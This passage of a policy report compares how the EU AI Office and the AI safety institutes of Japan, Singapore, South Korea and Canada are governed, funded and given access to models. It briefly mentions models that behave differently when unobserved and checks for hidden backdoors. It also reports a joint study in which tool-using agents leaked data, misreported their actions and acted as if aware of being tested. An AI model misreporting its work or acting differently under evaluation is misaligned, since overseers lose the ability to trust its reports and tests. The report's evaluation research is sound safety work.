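The drawback is that developers have more reason to be careful about what they say. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves oddly when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. Telling the UK institute brings free help from specialists, but telling the AI Office might also start a case, so the engineer will probably ask the legal department first. Mondaq already advises companies to put every reply to the Commission through "thorough internal review and verification". Such a review will make replies more accurate, but also slower and less forthcoming.

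A regulator's tests also have to meet a higher standard. An institute can publish a tentative result and correct it the following month, but if the Commission recalls a model because of a flawed test, it may lose in court and find the next case harder to win.

Unlike a safety institute, the Commission can't devote itself entirely to the most dramatic risks, because it also has to enforce rules on copyright, deepfakes and manipulation. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control.

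The Commission deals with guarded developers by talking to them first and keeping its formal powers in reserve. It has to take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, and it can make commitments on systemic risk legally binding and close the matter. Christoph thinks this could work well if the first talks produce firm commitments, but warns that accepting vague assurances would teach developers that the office avoids confrontation. The talks are confidential enough that outsiders will struggle to tell whether developers are making firm commitments or giving vague assurances.

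### Can a promoter of AI also police it?

The Commission openly describes two roles for DG CONNECT, writing in *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* that the department enforces the EU's rules on AI and wants Europe to become "a leading continent in AI innovation". The founding decision also gave the AI Office both roles, with tasks that include investigating developers and supporting European competitiveness. Judging by their names, only two of the Office's six units work mainly on rules and safety.

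This conflict probably matters less for American developers than for European ones. The Commission has no obvious commercial reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but it has much more reason to be lenient with Mistral, and it could seem unfairly hard on Mistral's foreign competitors. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The more immediate pressure on the Commission comes from the United States. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so it might want to delay a case for reasons unrelated to the model. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission has not obviously given way so far. It fined Google in July under a different law, and by early December it was reportedly preparing to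 investigate two leading American AI companies.

The Commission can also propose changes to the law it enforces. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The final amendments left its powers over general-purpose models in place and added a promise that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The promise is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular sum.

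### The case for a separate agency

The original text of *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028. By August 2029 it must also report on whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement, even though such an agency would take some of the Commission's own power. The Commission must assess the question again by 2031.

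A separate agency could have its own budget and a head with a fixed term. DG CONNECT could no longer move the testers to other work, and nobody in the agency would have to promote European AI. A finding against an American company would also look less like a move in a trade dispute. Developers might share more with an agency that only tested models and left punishment to the Commission. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, which cannot fine anyone under the Act. That is consistent with this idea, but a single offer is weak evidence for it.

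The official reason for keeping the powers in the Commission is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 162*. Centralisation is a good reason not to divide the work among 27 countries, and Christoph points out that divided enforcement has slowed the EU's data protection law. But a separate EU agency would also centralise the work. Synergies are a stronger reason to choose the Commission, because its DG CONNECT also enforces the law on online platforms, which increasingly include chatbots.

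There are also practical reasons to keep the AI Office inside the Commission. The Commission set it up in weeks, whereas an agency would have needed a new law. EU case law going back to the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 also limits how much discretion EU institutions can give an agency, so the Commission might still have to make the final decision on recalling a model. An agency would not by itself solve the hiring problem, since EU agencies generally use the same pay scales as the Commission.

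For now, the shortage of testers is probably a bigger weakness than their place in the Commission. Moving a unit of 40 people to a separate agency, away from the lawyers and platform specialists it works with, could easily weaken it. The argument for an agency will be much stronger if the Commission drops or delays a well-founded case for political reasons. Its handling of Anthropic and OpenAI will be the first real evidence of whether it does.

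### The six questions in December 2026

| Question | Answer for the EU AI Office |
|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | Largely. The AI Act fixes the powers and duties, but it gives them to the Commission, which can reorganise the office. |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | The Commission. The Act gives the head no fixed term. |
| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | The Commission allocates staff and money within the EU's annual budget. The Act requires "adequate resources" but names no sum. |
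| Who decides what it publishes? | The Commission. Article 92 does not oblige it to publish its evaluations. |
| Does it have a legal right to access models? | Yes, since 2 August 2026, on the grounds set out in the Act. Its reach over models still in testing is in dispute. |
| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Yes. DG CONNECT promotes European AI, and so does the AI Office itself. |

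## How does Japan run one institute for many ministries?

Twelve ministries and agencies have a say in Japan's AI safety institute. Its staff work at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry (METI). The Cabinet Office coordinates the ministries. This arrangement let Japan open the institute within weeks, but in its first two years the institute mostly wrote guides for companies and did little testing of frontier models. Since December 2025 the government has been trying to make it more like Britain's.

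### What the IPA is

The IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a Japanese type of public body legally separate from its ministry. A minister appoints its head and sets its goals for several years at a time, and the agency manages itself in between. Since April 2025, METI has shared supervision of the IPA with the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own computing.

Before 2024 the IPA worked mainly on cybersecurity and computing skills. It certifies the security of products, works on software flaws and helps organisations respond to targeted attacks. It also writes skill standards and runs the national exam for IT engineers. About 740,000 people applied for the exam in fiscal year 2024 and 250,000 passed, according to *情報処理技術者試験の見直しについて（検討案）* (2026), a proposal to revise the exam.

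The agency has since taken on new work on national cybersecurity and, from August 2025, investments and loan guarantees for chips and AI, according to *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (Matano, 2026), a presentation by an IPA executive. The agency that houses Japan's safety institute therefore also helps finance the AI industry. In 2026 the IPA announced a new English name, the Innovation Platform Agency, which keeps the old initials.

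### Why the institute went there

Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's first secretary-general, said in answers to a seminar audience that the institute was placed in the IPA partly because the IPA already had a Security Center, whose research covered AI (*当日寄せられたご質問と回答*, 2024). METI also offered the knowledge and contacts it had built up through the IPA and another of its research bodies.

Speed was probably another reason. The institute opened eight weeks after its announcement, too soon for parliament to create a new agency, and the IPA could already hire people and sign contracts. Even so, Hiramoto said in a lecture, *AI 規制について* (2024), that the institute began full operation only in April 2024. He called it a "behind-the-scenes" body that gives technical support to the Cabinet Office and others.

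### From the ministries down to the secretariat

At the top is a liaison conference of senior officials, usually heads of bureaus, who discuss government policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office runs it. The other members from government are:

- the Cabinet Secretariat, through its national security and cybersecurity offices
- the National Police Agency and the Digital Agency
- the ministries of internal affairs, foreign affairs, education, health, agriculture, economy, transport and defence

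The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined the conference after its first meeting, on 29 February 2024. That meeting lasted 35 minutes, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Sanae Takaichi, then a minister in the Cabinet Office and now prime minister, attended. The conference did not hold its third meeting until March 2025, so it can hardly have directed the institute's daily work.

Below the conference, the institute's director chairs a steering committee of less senior officials and representatives of research bodies. Under the committee's rules, *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), it meets about once a month, and a smaller group meets about once a week. When ministries need to negotiate an issue, the institute's staff ask the Cabinet Office for help.

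The secretariat at the IPA does the institute's work. It had five teams in June 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024) and six by March 2026. The organisation chart published in July 2026 shows three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

The institute also has partnership agreements with five research and technical bodies:

- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology
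- RIKEN, a large research institute for the natural sciences
- the National Institute of Informatics
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST)
- the IPA itself

In principle the conference sets policy and the steering committee turns it into projects, but the largest recent decisions came from the prime minister and the Cabinet Office.

The director, Akiko Murakami, has led the institute since it opened. The July chart shows the post inside the IPA, so the agency's head probably appoints the director, presumably with the government's agreement. Murakami is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, which is unusual for the head of a public testing body. An insurer has less at stake in the test results than a developer does, but it still buys and uses AI.

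### Guides for companies, few tests of models

Most of the institute's publications help companies test their own AI. One guide sets out what an evaluation should cover, and another explains red-teaming. The institute revised both in March 2025. It added material on systems that handle images as well as text, along with detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype. That September it released a free tool that turns the guides into tests. By March 2026 it had also published guides to data quality, AI incidents and the job of a company's chief AI officer.

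The institute's staff also serve as secretaries for Japan's work on international AI standards, and they chaired the committees that drafted two national standards. More than 30 organisations joined the institute's working groups on subjects such as robotics and health care.

The evidence from this period supports the contrast with Britain. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes all this work, along with joint tests with other institutes, but reports no test of an unreleased model and presents in-house evaluation as a future plan. The institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but early access to models is not among the main items the Cabinet Office lists, which are sharing information, developing tests and exchanging views on where AI is going.

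In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its April draft plan for strengthening the institute, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had produced only guides for companies. This is slightly unfair, given the joint tests. The institute was also not checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

Other organisations did some of the technical work that the institute published under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics prepared data for making Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute gave that data to other countries. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output. Using partners is sensible for a small body, but it does not build the institute's own skill in testing. The Cabinet Office also wrote that the institute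 had failed to become a "control tower" for the research bodies, and that it merely used their results.

### Is the structure or the money to blame?

The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money. The Japan AI Safety Institute also blamed its structure, calling itself a "virtual organization" whose many participants follow different rules for handling information. It said its layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly and limits on civil servants' pay made hiring difficult.

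The original mandate, which did not include testing particular models, probably mattered as much as either. More money would have let the institute write better guides, but would not by itself have made it a testing laboratory.

The structure probably strengthened this tendency. An agency that writes skill standards and certifies products knows how to produce guidance that thousands of companies can use. Guides also suit a group of twelve ministries because each can have its own, such as one on hospitals for the health ministry and one on robots for the economy ministry, while a test of whether a frontier model can hack a power grid is more useful to the security agencies than to most of the others.

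Different rules for handling information would be a particular problem for pre-deployment testing. Involving a dozen ministries and five partner bodies makes it harder to promise a developer that only a few people will see the test results. The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to protect such information.

### What the AI law changed

Parliament passed Japan's first AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law mainly promotes the use of AI, though it also lets the government investigate AI companies and give them guidance. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes the state's authority under the law as weak. The law did not create the institute or set its duties.

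The law matters to the institute mainly because it requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported that goal earlier in the month, based on a draft of the plan.

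On 19 December the ruling Liberal Democratic Party issued an emergency proposal to strengthen the institute, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It said developers around the world should commission the institute to test frontier models before release. The party also asked every ministry to lend staff, and wanted the institute to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants. The same day Takaichi, by then prime minister, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, "on a par with Britain".

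| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 25 or 26 |
| April 2026 | 31, including people who also work for the IPA or RIKEN |
| Goal for fiscal year 2026 | 60 |
| Goal for fiscal year 2028 | 100 |
| Prime minister's goal, with no date | 200 |

The Cabinet Office's roadmap reaches only half of the prime minister's goal by fiscal year 2028. The comparison with Britain depends on which staff are counted. The Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people at the UK institute in September 2025, but only 90 were specialists, which may explain why other sources give a figure of about 100.

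In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Five would work on guidelines for particular sectors, data quality and certification, three on security and three on administration. The other two would handle foreign relations and a survey of how people use AI. These officials would do little to improve the testing of frontier models, although the institute was also hiring researchers.

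### What the new money buys

The government gave the institute ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal year 2024. In the next supplementary budget, it set aside ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much, to strengthen the institute. At the exchange rates the Cabinet Office used, the larger sum is nearly six times the US center's $10 million a year and about two-thirds of the UK institute's £66 million a year. But a supplementary budget doesn't guarantee funding in later years.

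Some of the institute's money pays AIST, rather than the institute's own staff, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. In a METI plan that Japan's Cabinet Office published in January 2026, money passes from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to the IPA, then to private contractors. The plan's targets include one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new AI systems, three datasets and one evaluation program. These products are useful, but a contractor can deliver all of them without the institute learning to test a frontier model.

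The roadmap does include such testing. The institute is to build a test environment first, then examine risks such as whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. If it has the staff and equipment by 2028 but still publishes mostly guides, a shortage of money will seem an unlikely reason.

### A more urgent plan

The cabinet revised its AI plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after adopting it. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* linked the early revision to rapid advances in AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government told the institute to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, including their hacking abilities. It also promised a way to ensure that ministries use the results to improve their rules and guidelines. The institute's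 links to twelve ministries could help with this, because a finding about hospital software could go directly to the health ministry.

The ruling party wanted the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute and to provide stable funding alongside METI. This would give the Cabinet Office, which leads AI policy, formal responsibility for the institute, but the office noted that it would require a change in the law. The government had not made this change by July, when the institute's chart still named only METI and the Digital Agency as supervisors of the IPA.

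A stronger AI law may come sooner. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyber-attacks. An earlier draft would also have required them to report to the government, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). That draft covered foreign companies and penalised only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

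The institute would probably help assess these reports, since the Cabinet Office already wants it to give technical support to investigations under the current law. The government would learn more about a model from the reports than it does now. But a developer could meet a duty to report without letting anyone in Japan test the model.

### The six questions in December 2026

| Question | Answer for the Japanese institute |
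|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | No. The IPA has one, but no law creates the institute or fixes its duties. |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | Probably the head of the IPA, whom a minister appoints. No law gives the director a fixed term. |
| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | The government, through the IPA. The recent increase came from a one-year supplementary budget. |
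| Who decides what it publishes? | Probably the director, who chairs a steering committee on which the ministries sit. |
| Does it have a legal right to access models? | No. It relies on cooperation from developers. |
| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Yes. METI promotes industry, and the IPA helps finance chips and AI. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to help make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. |

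## Why did Singapore, South Korea and Canada turn to research organisations?

All three governments already paid for AI researchers somewhere, and using them was probably quicker than building a testing team from nothing. Singapore gave a university centre the title of national institute. South Korea opened a new unit inside a state research institute. Canada kept its institute in a ministry but runs the research through two other bodies. (Japan also used an existing public body, but the IPA was more a certification agency than a laboratory.)

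These arrangements have produced useful open studies of how AI systems behave, and government guidance has drawn on some of Singapore's work. There is much less evidence that any of the three institutes regularly examines frontier models before release.

### Singapore's university centre

The Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) on 1 November 2022, according to its *About Us* page. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, gave it S$50 million for five years. The centre worked on "trust tech", which includes ways to analyse personal data without exposing it and ways to check that an AI system performs as expected, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*.

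IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre Singapore's national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the day after Singapore signed the Seoul Statement (Digital Trust Centre, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Singapore could move that fast because the centre already had a budget, a building and a director, Professor Lam Kwok Yan.

Alongside its work on AI safety, the centre still funds university research, helps companies turn ideas into products and lets businesses try out new ways of sharing data. It also aims to train 100 specialists in digital trust, but that target covers the whole field and is a poor guide to how many people test AI. The UK institute, by contrast, works almost entirely on AI safety.

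The grant began on 1 October 2022, so it should run out in autumn 2027. IMDA and the foundation will then have to decide whether to renew it and on what terms.

### Who speaks for the Singapore institute?

The centre does the technical work, though IMDA also takes part in it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* calls IMDA the "overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA develops policy and represents the institute in dealings with other countries. It is a statutory board, created by law, but it still carries out the government's digital policy.

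The institute's agreements also involve the Ministry of Digital Development and Information or IMDA. In November 2024 the ministry signed an arrangement with the European Commission for the institute to cooperate with the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety*, 2024). An agreement with Britain that month covered IMDA and the British technology ministry as well as the two institutes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026, and the ministry signed one with Anthropic in October.

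University researchers can work on a test without also having to negotiate with foreign governments. They can collaborate with companies and other universities, and publish under their own names. NTU had worked with industry before the designation, including on a laboratory for digital trust and cybersecurity that it opened with Mastercard in 2022.

But the university cannot promise a developer that the government will keep a result secret or act on it, and it cannot change a rule when a test reveals a problem. The institute depends on IMDA for those things, and IMDA can do some of the testing without it. In July 2026 the American research group FAR.AI announced that it was working with IMDA on the risks of advanced AI (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026). An IMDA policy director said the two would assess how persuasive chatbots are, as part of IMDA's own efforts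 to understand frontier AI. If the institute's findings became inconvenient, IMDA could commission more of its testing elsewhere.

### What the agreement with Anthropic gave Singapore

The October agreement covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response. Singapore's safety institute was almost two and a half years old when Anthropic opened its office there. At the opening, Ben Mann, a co-founder of the company, said it was important to work with safety institutes "like the new one in Singapore" (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*).

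The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the agreement gave Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. Any organisation could apply to a programme to test the company's latest launched models in its own cybersecurity work.

This is probably because Singapore has less to offer or withhold than the United States does, whoever employs its testers. It would be unfair to blame the university, since Britain's institute sits at the centre of government and also missed Mythos 5.1.

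Singapore's government also has money in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which first invested in 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC is separate from both IMDA and NTU, and there is no sign that it has influenced any test. Still, a damaging finding about Claude could cost the state money. Hosting the institute at a university or moving it to another ministry would not remove that conflict.

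IMDA has a more ordinary conflict, because it exists to develop the digital economy. CFG observed in 2024 that Singapore's centre had to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. The centre also has a promotional role, since its stated aims include growing Singapore's trust technology industry.

### A unit inside a South Korean state laboratory

South Korea's government decided in October 2024 to put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its tasks include research on AI misuse and loss of control, The Korea Times (2024) reported at the opening.

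Two weeks earlier, the science ministry announced the first director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Kim's three-year term ends on 11 November 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). Few heads of safety institutes have a fixed term. A fixed term gives Kim some protection, though the rules for dismissal matter as much as its length.

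Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reports that Bang Seung-chan, ETRI's president at the time, had raised the possibility of recruiting Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI centre at Naver Cloud. Naver develops its own models, so Ha knew the technology well, but he would have just left a company the institute might have to test. Choosing an academic instead avoided that problem.

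Kim described the institute to reporters as "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and promised that it would help Korean AI companies expand abroad (Asia Business Daily, *AI Safety Research Institute Director*). Kim also said the institute should join international discussions of safety standards, and that Korea's AI law should be compatible with the EU's. A company that has passed a recognised test in Korea might then avoid repeating it in Europe. That would help exporters, but it would also give the institute a reason to prefer tests that Korean companies can pass.

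The same article contrasted the institute's limited staff with the 130 people then at the UK institute. The tentative budget of 10 to 20 billion won a year was roughly US$7 million to US$14 million at the exchange rates of the time, so the institute's financial disadvantage was less obvious relative to the American center than to the British one.

### How the government steers ETRI

ETRI is a separate legal body with its own president and scientists, but the state pays for most of its work, and the science ministry oversees it through a council for government-funded research institutes. The ministry can therefore influence the safety institute by issuing instructions through the council and ETRI, or by deciding which research to fund.

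The second way is changing, because the government is abolishing South Korea's project-based system. Under that system, state laboratories competed for government projects to cover much of their costs, and scientists could struggle to pay a team to study something no ministry had asked for. In September 2026, ETRI's new president, Park Se-woong, said the laboratory would stop depending on government contracts and concentrate on "national missions", with AI at the centre (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*).

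This could give the safety institute steadier funding, because a national mission should outlast a single contract. It could also reduce the institute's freedom, since the government will have a large say in what counts as a mission. Testing frontier models would easily qualify, but a study questioning whether Korea should deploy AI agents in its ministries might not.

ETRI, which hosts South Korea's institute, also gives it some freedom in hiring. The government relaxed its rules for public research institutes in 2024, and Asia Business Daily linked this to ETRI's search for a leading scholar to run the new body. Japan's institute, by contrast, has complained that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring hard.

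ETRI's other work is harder to reconcile with safety testing, because it includes helping to build the kind of model that its safety institute exists to test. In 2025 ETRI joined a consortium led by the AI arm of the games company NC. The consortium was one of five teams that the science ministry chose to develop a Korean foundation model (ETRI describes its part in its web magazine). If the institute found that a model from the consortium readily explained how to make a nerve agent, the testers would be reporting a failure by colleagues in the same organisation, on a project that their ministry had selected.

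In September 2026, when several leaders of American AI companies were calling for a slower pace, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that his country was in no position to slow down. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that Bae wanted safeguards so that research and industry could go faster. The institute is therefore clearly useful to the government, as long as its findings suggest a safeguard and not a delay.

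### What the AI Basic Act says about the institute

Of the three countries, only South Korea has a law that provides for its institute. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute that studies the risks of AI and cooperates with others, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

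The institute has its own article in the Act, Article 12. Parliament amended the Act shortly before it took effect, but the version of 20 January 2026 still contains the article (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). A minister would need parliament's agreement to remove the institute from the Act.

The law secures a place for a safety institute more firmly than it secures the current one at ETRI. A minister who may establish, designate or operate an institute has considerable freedom over its form. The minister could move the role from ETRI to another laboratory, or into the ministry, without a change to the wording that the Stimson Center describes.

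Article 32 of the Act also requires companies whose systems exceed a threshold of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to deal with incidents and send the results to the science minister, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The ministry will probably need the institute's help to judge these reports, but the institute sees them only if the ministry passes them on. As with the reports proposed in Japan, the duty does not give outsiders access to the model.

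*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that parliament should amend Article 12 of the law to let the institute test AI systems already in use, monitor their failures and publish the findings. It also argued for dropping the computing threshold, because the computing power used in training does not reliably predict how dangerous a system is. A small model that decides who gets emergency treatment could do more harm than a large one that writes advertising copy.

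ITIF's proposal would make the institute more useful to the public, but testing a system in use does not always require legal powers, since anyone can test a chatbot that is on sale. Legal powers matter more for testing a system that a hospital or bank runs internally, or for getting records of what went wrong after launch.

The institute's host has not changed so far. In April 2026, ETRI still listed the institute among its divisions, alongside laboratories for computing and telecommunications. In October it was still operating in Seongnam, the city that includes Pangyo.

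### Canada keeps the institute and shares out the research

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 as part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry responsible for industry. Only its research is based outside the ministry, in two streams that differ in who chooses the projects.

CIFAR, a charity that brings together researchers from different universities and countries, runs the first stream. Researchers propose the questions and CIFAR selects the projects. CIFAR had already managed much of Canada's public funding for AI research. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, runs the second stream, in which the government sets the priorities.

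CIFAR and the National Research Council suit different questions. A professor would apply to CIFAR to study whether a model's written reasoning matches how it actually reached its answer, while a minister would ask the National Research Council whether an AI agent could break into the tax agency's computers. Few academics would propose the tax agency project, since they could not get into the agency's systems and might not be free to publish the result. Officials dealing with a crisis would be unlikely to order the study of model reasoning, though it might matter more in the long run.

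The C$50 million from the 2024 budget has to pay for both streams and the ministry's office. How much of the work ministers can direct depends on how that money is divided, so it can't be judged from the total. Scientists would choose most of the work if CIFAR received a large share, while a large share for the National Research Council would make the institute more like an ordinary government laboratory.

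CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that the institute received C$50 million in that year's national AI strategy. This is the same amount as in 2024, so it may be the same money counted again. If it is new money, the government has doubled its commitment.

On 3 December 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced a smaller, more targeted payment of C$2 million for the institute to study AI-enabled cyber-attacks, protect AI agents and detect new threats earlier. Days before, an attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The government could turn to the institute because the government had kept some control over its research. An institute made up only of academics with five-year grants would have found it harder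 to change course so quickly.

The Canadian government committed C$150 million to the work of Yoshua Bengio (Global News, *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*, 2026), the country's largest recent investment in AI safety and three times what the institute received in 2024. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build a new kind of AI that is safe by design. This is different work from testing other companies' models, so the larger sum does not prove that the government neglected the institute. But it fits a wider Canadian habit of paying scientists outside the government to choose their own approach.

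### What the Singaporean and Korean researchers found

The best way to judge a research host is by its research. In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint study of whether AI agents leak sensitive information when nobody is trying to trick them. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. Most earlier studies of leaks looked at deliberate attacks.

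The teams gave three agents 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks. In one, an agent had to prepare two new employees for their jobs, using files their predecessors had left. The files mixed useful handover notes with private material, and the agent had to pass on only the notes.

Each institute built its own version of the test environment, in which a second AI model played the human user and answered the agent's questions. The teams then checked every step the agent had taken, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. A typical criterion was whether the agent had put a password or access key in an email. If the teams had checked only the agent's final answer, they would have missed a key that it had sent to the wrong person along the way.

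An agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it, so an incompetent agent can look safe. The researchers therefore excluded a safety criterion from the scoring when the agent never reached the relevant step, and counted separately how often this happened.

None of the three agents completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task while opening records they did not need or sending information to the wrong people. Some also misreported what they had done, and some behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation. The last finding raises doubts about the test method, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently at work.

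The study is good evidence for the research model. Its eight authors, four from each institute, explain their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, and they report the mistakes made by the AI model that graded the results. The work required no secret information, since the teams invented most of the data and ran most of the tools on their own machines. The question also matters to any company that gives an agent access to its email.

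### From a study to government guidance

In Singapore, at least one line of research contributed to practical guidance, despite critics' worry that findings from research hosts stay in journals. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for organisations that want to test AI agents, with instructions to examine an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as the result. This is also a main lesson of the joint study. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the kit draws on the institute's testing and on advice from more than 20 companies and testers.

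The kit came out four months after the study, which is quick for public guidance, probably because IMDA both helps with the institute's tests and writes the guidance. Without such a partner, a university centre could have waited years for an official to read the same paper.

Singapore's institute also specialises in languages. Developers tend to test safeguards most thoroughly in English, so a chatbot that refuses a request in English may grant it in Malay. In 2026 the institute ran an exercise in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and regional languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) reported inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. The institute has also led part of the network's joint testing.

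In related work, Canada's and Singapore's institutes together studied whether AI models grade answers consistently across languages. Testers often use one model to grade another's answers. If the grading model were more lenient in French than in English, a Canadian tester could wrongly conclude that the tested model was safer in French.

The institute also contributes to the scientific exchange that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. A university suits this work because scientists from rival countries can attend a research meeting without negotiating on behalf of their governments. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), calls for agreed risk thresholds and for secure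 facilities where outsiders can examine models. The three institutes could use such facilities themselves.

Public praise is a poorer measure of influence. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, found it "encouraging" that OpenAI had mentioned the institute in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. At a conference in Montreal in September 2026, Solomon did not say directly whether AI threatened human existence, but pointed to the Canadian institute's funding as evidence that the government was acting. Both ministers used the institutes to support a policy, but neither mentioned an institute's finding that had changed one.

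### Can a research host keep secrets?

Some national security tests require classified knowledge, such as which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest. A university that relies on visiting researchers, students and open publication is poorly suited to keeping such knowledge secret.

Singapore's published work fits this limit. It deals with languages, office agents and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while other agencies handle more of the security work. The Cyber Security Agency has worked with FAR.AI on securing agents, and IMDA runs a task force on AI-enabled threats to telecoms and media. This division is sensible, but it could leave the government with two separate assessments of the same model.

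South Korea's institute has gone further into sensitive subjects. When a reporter for the Korean technology newspaper Electronic Times visited in October 2026, it was testing recent Korean and foreign models for risky abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action (정, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, 2026). An institute hosted by a research organisation can therefore still do such work. It is unclear from the article whether the institute had any of the models before their release.

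ETRI also works with the armed forces. In November 2026 the defence procurement agency named it one of three leading research bodies for military AI, to help smaller companies develop and test prototypes of weapons systems, as Segye Ilbo's *방위사업청, AI 분야 선도연구기관 3곳 지정* reports. ETRI therefore presumably has ways to protect secrets, though whether the safety institute can use them depends on the institute's own staff and security rules. The objection that research institutes cannot hold secrets is too general, and it applies more to NTU than to ETRI or Canada's National Research Council.

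Secure rooms would not guarantee early access. In September 2026 the prime ministers of Singapore and Canada endorsed a statement by more than 20 leaders that called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators. Neither country had given its own institute a right to such access. Singapore had said in 2024 that it had no immediate plans for a general AI law, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*.

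Singapore's institute, IMDA and Microsoft plan a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators should get access to frontier models (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*). The paper should benefit from Microsoft's knowledge of how developers control access, but Microsoft also has an interest in conditions that suit it.

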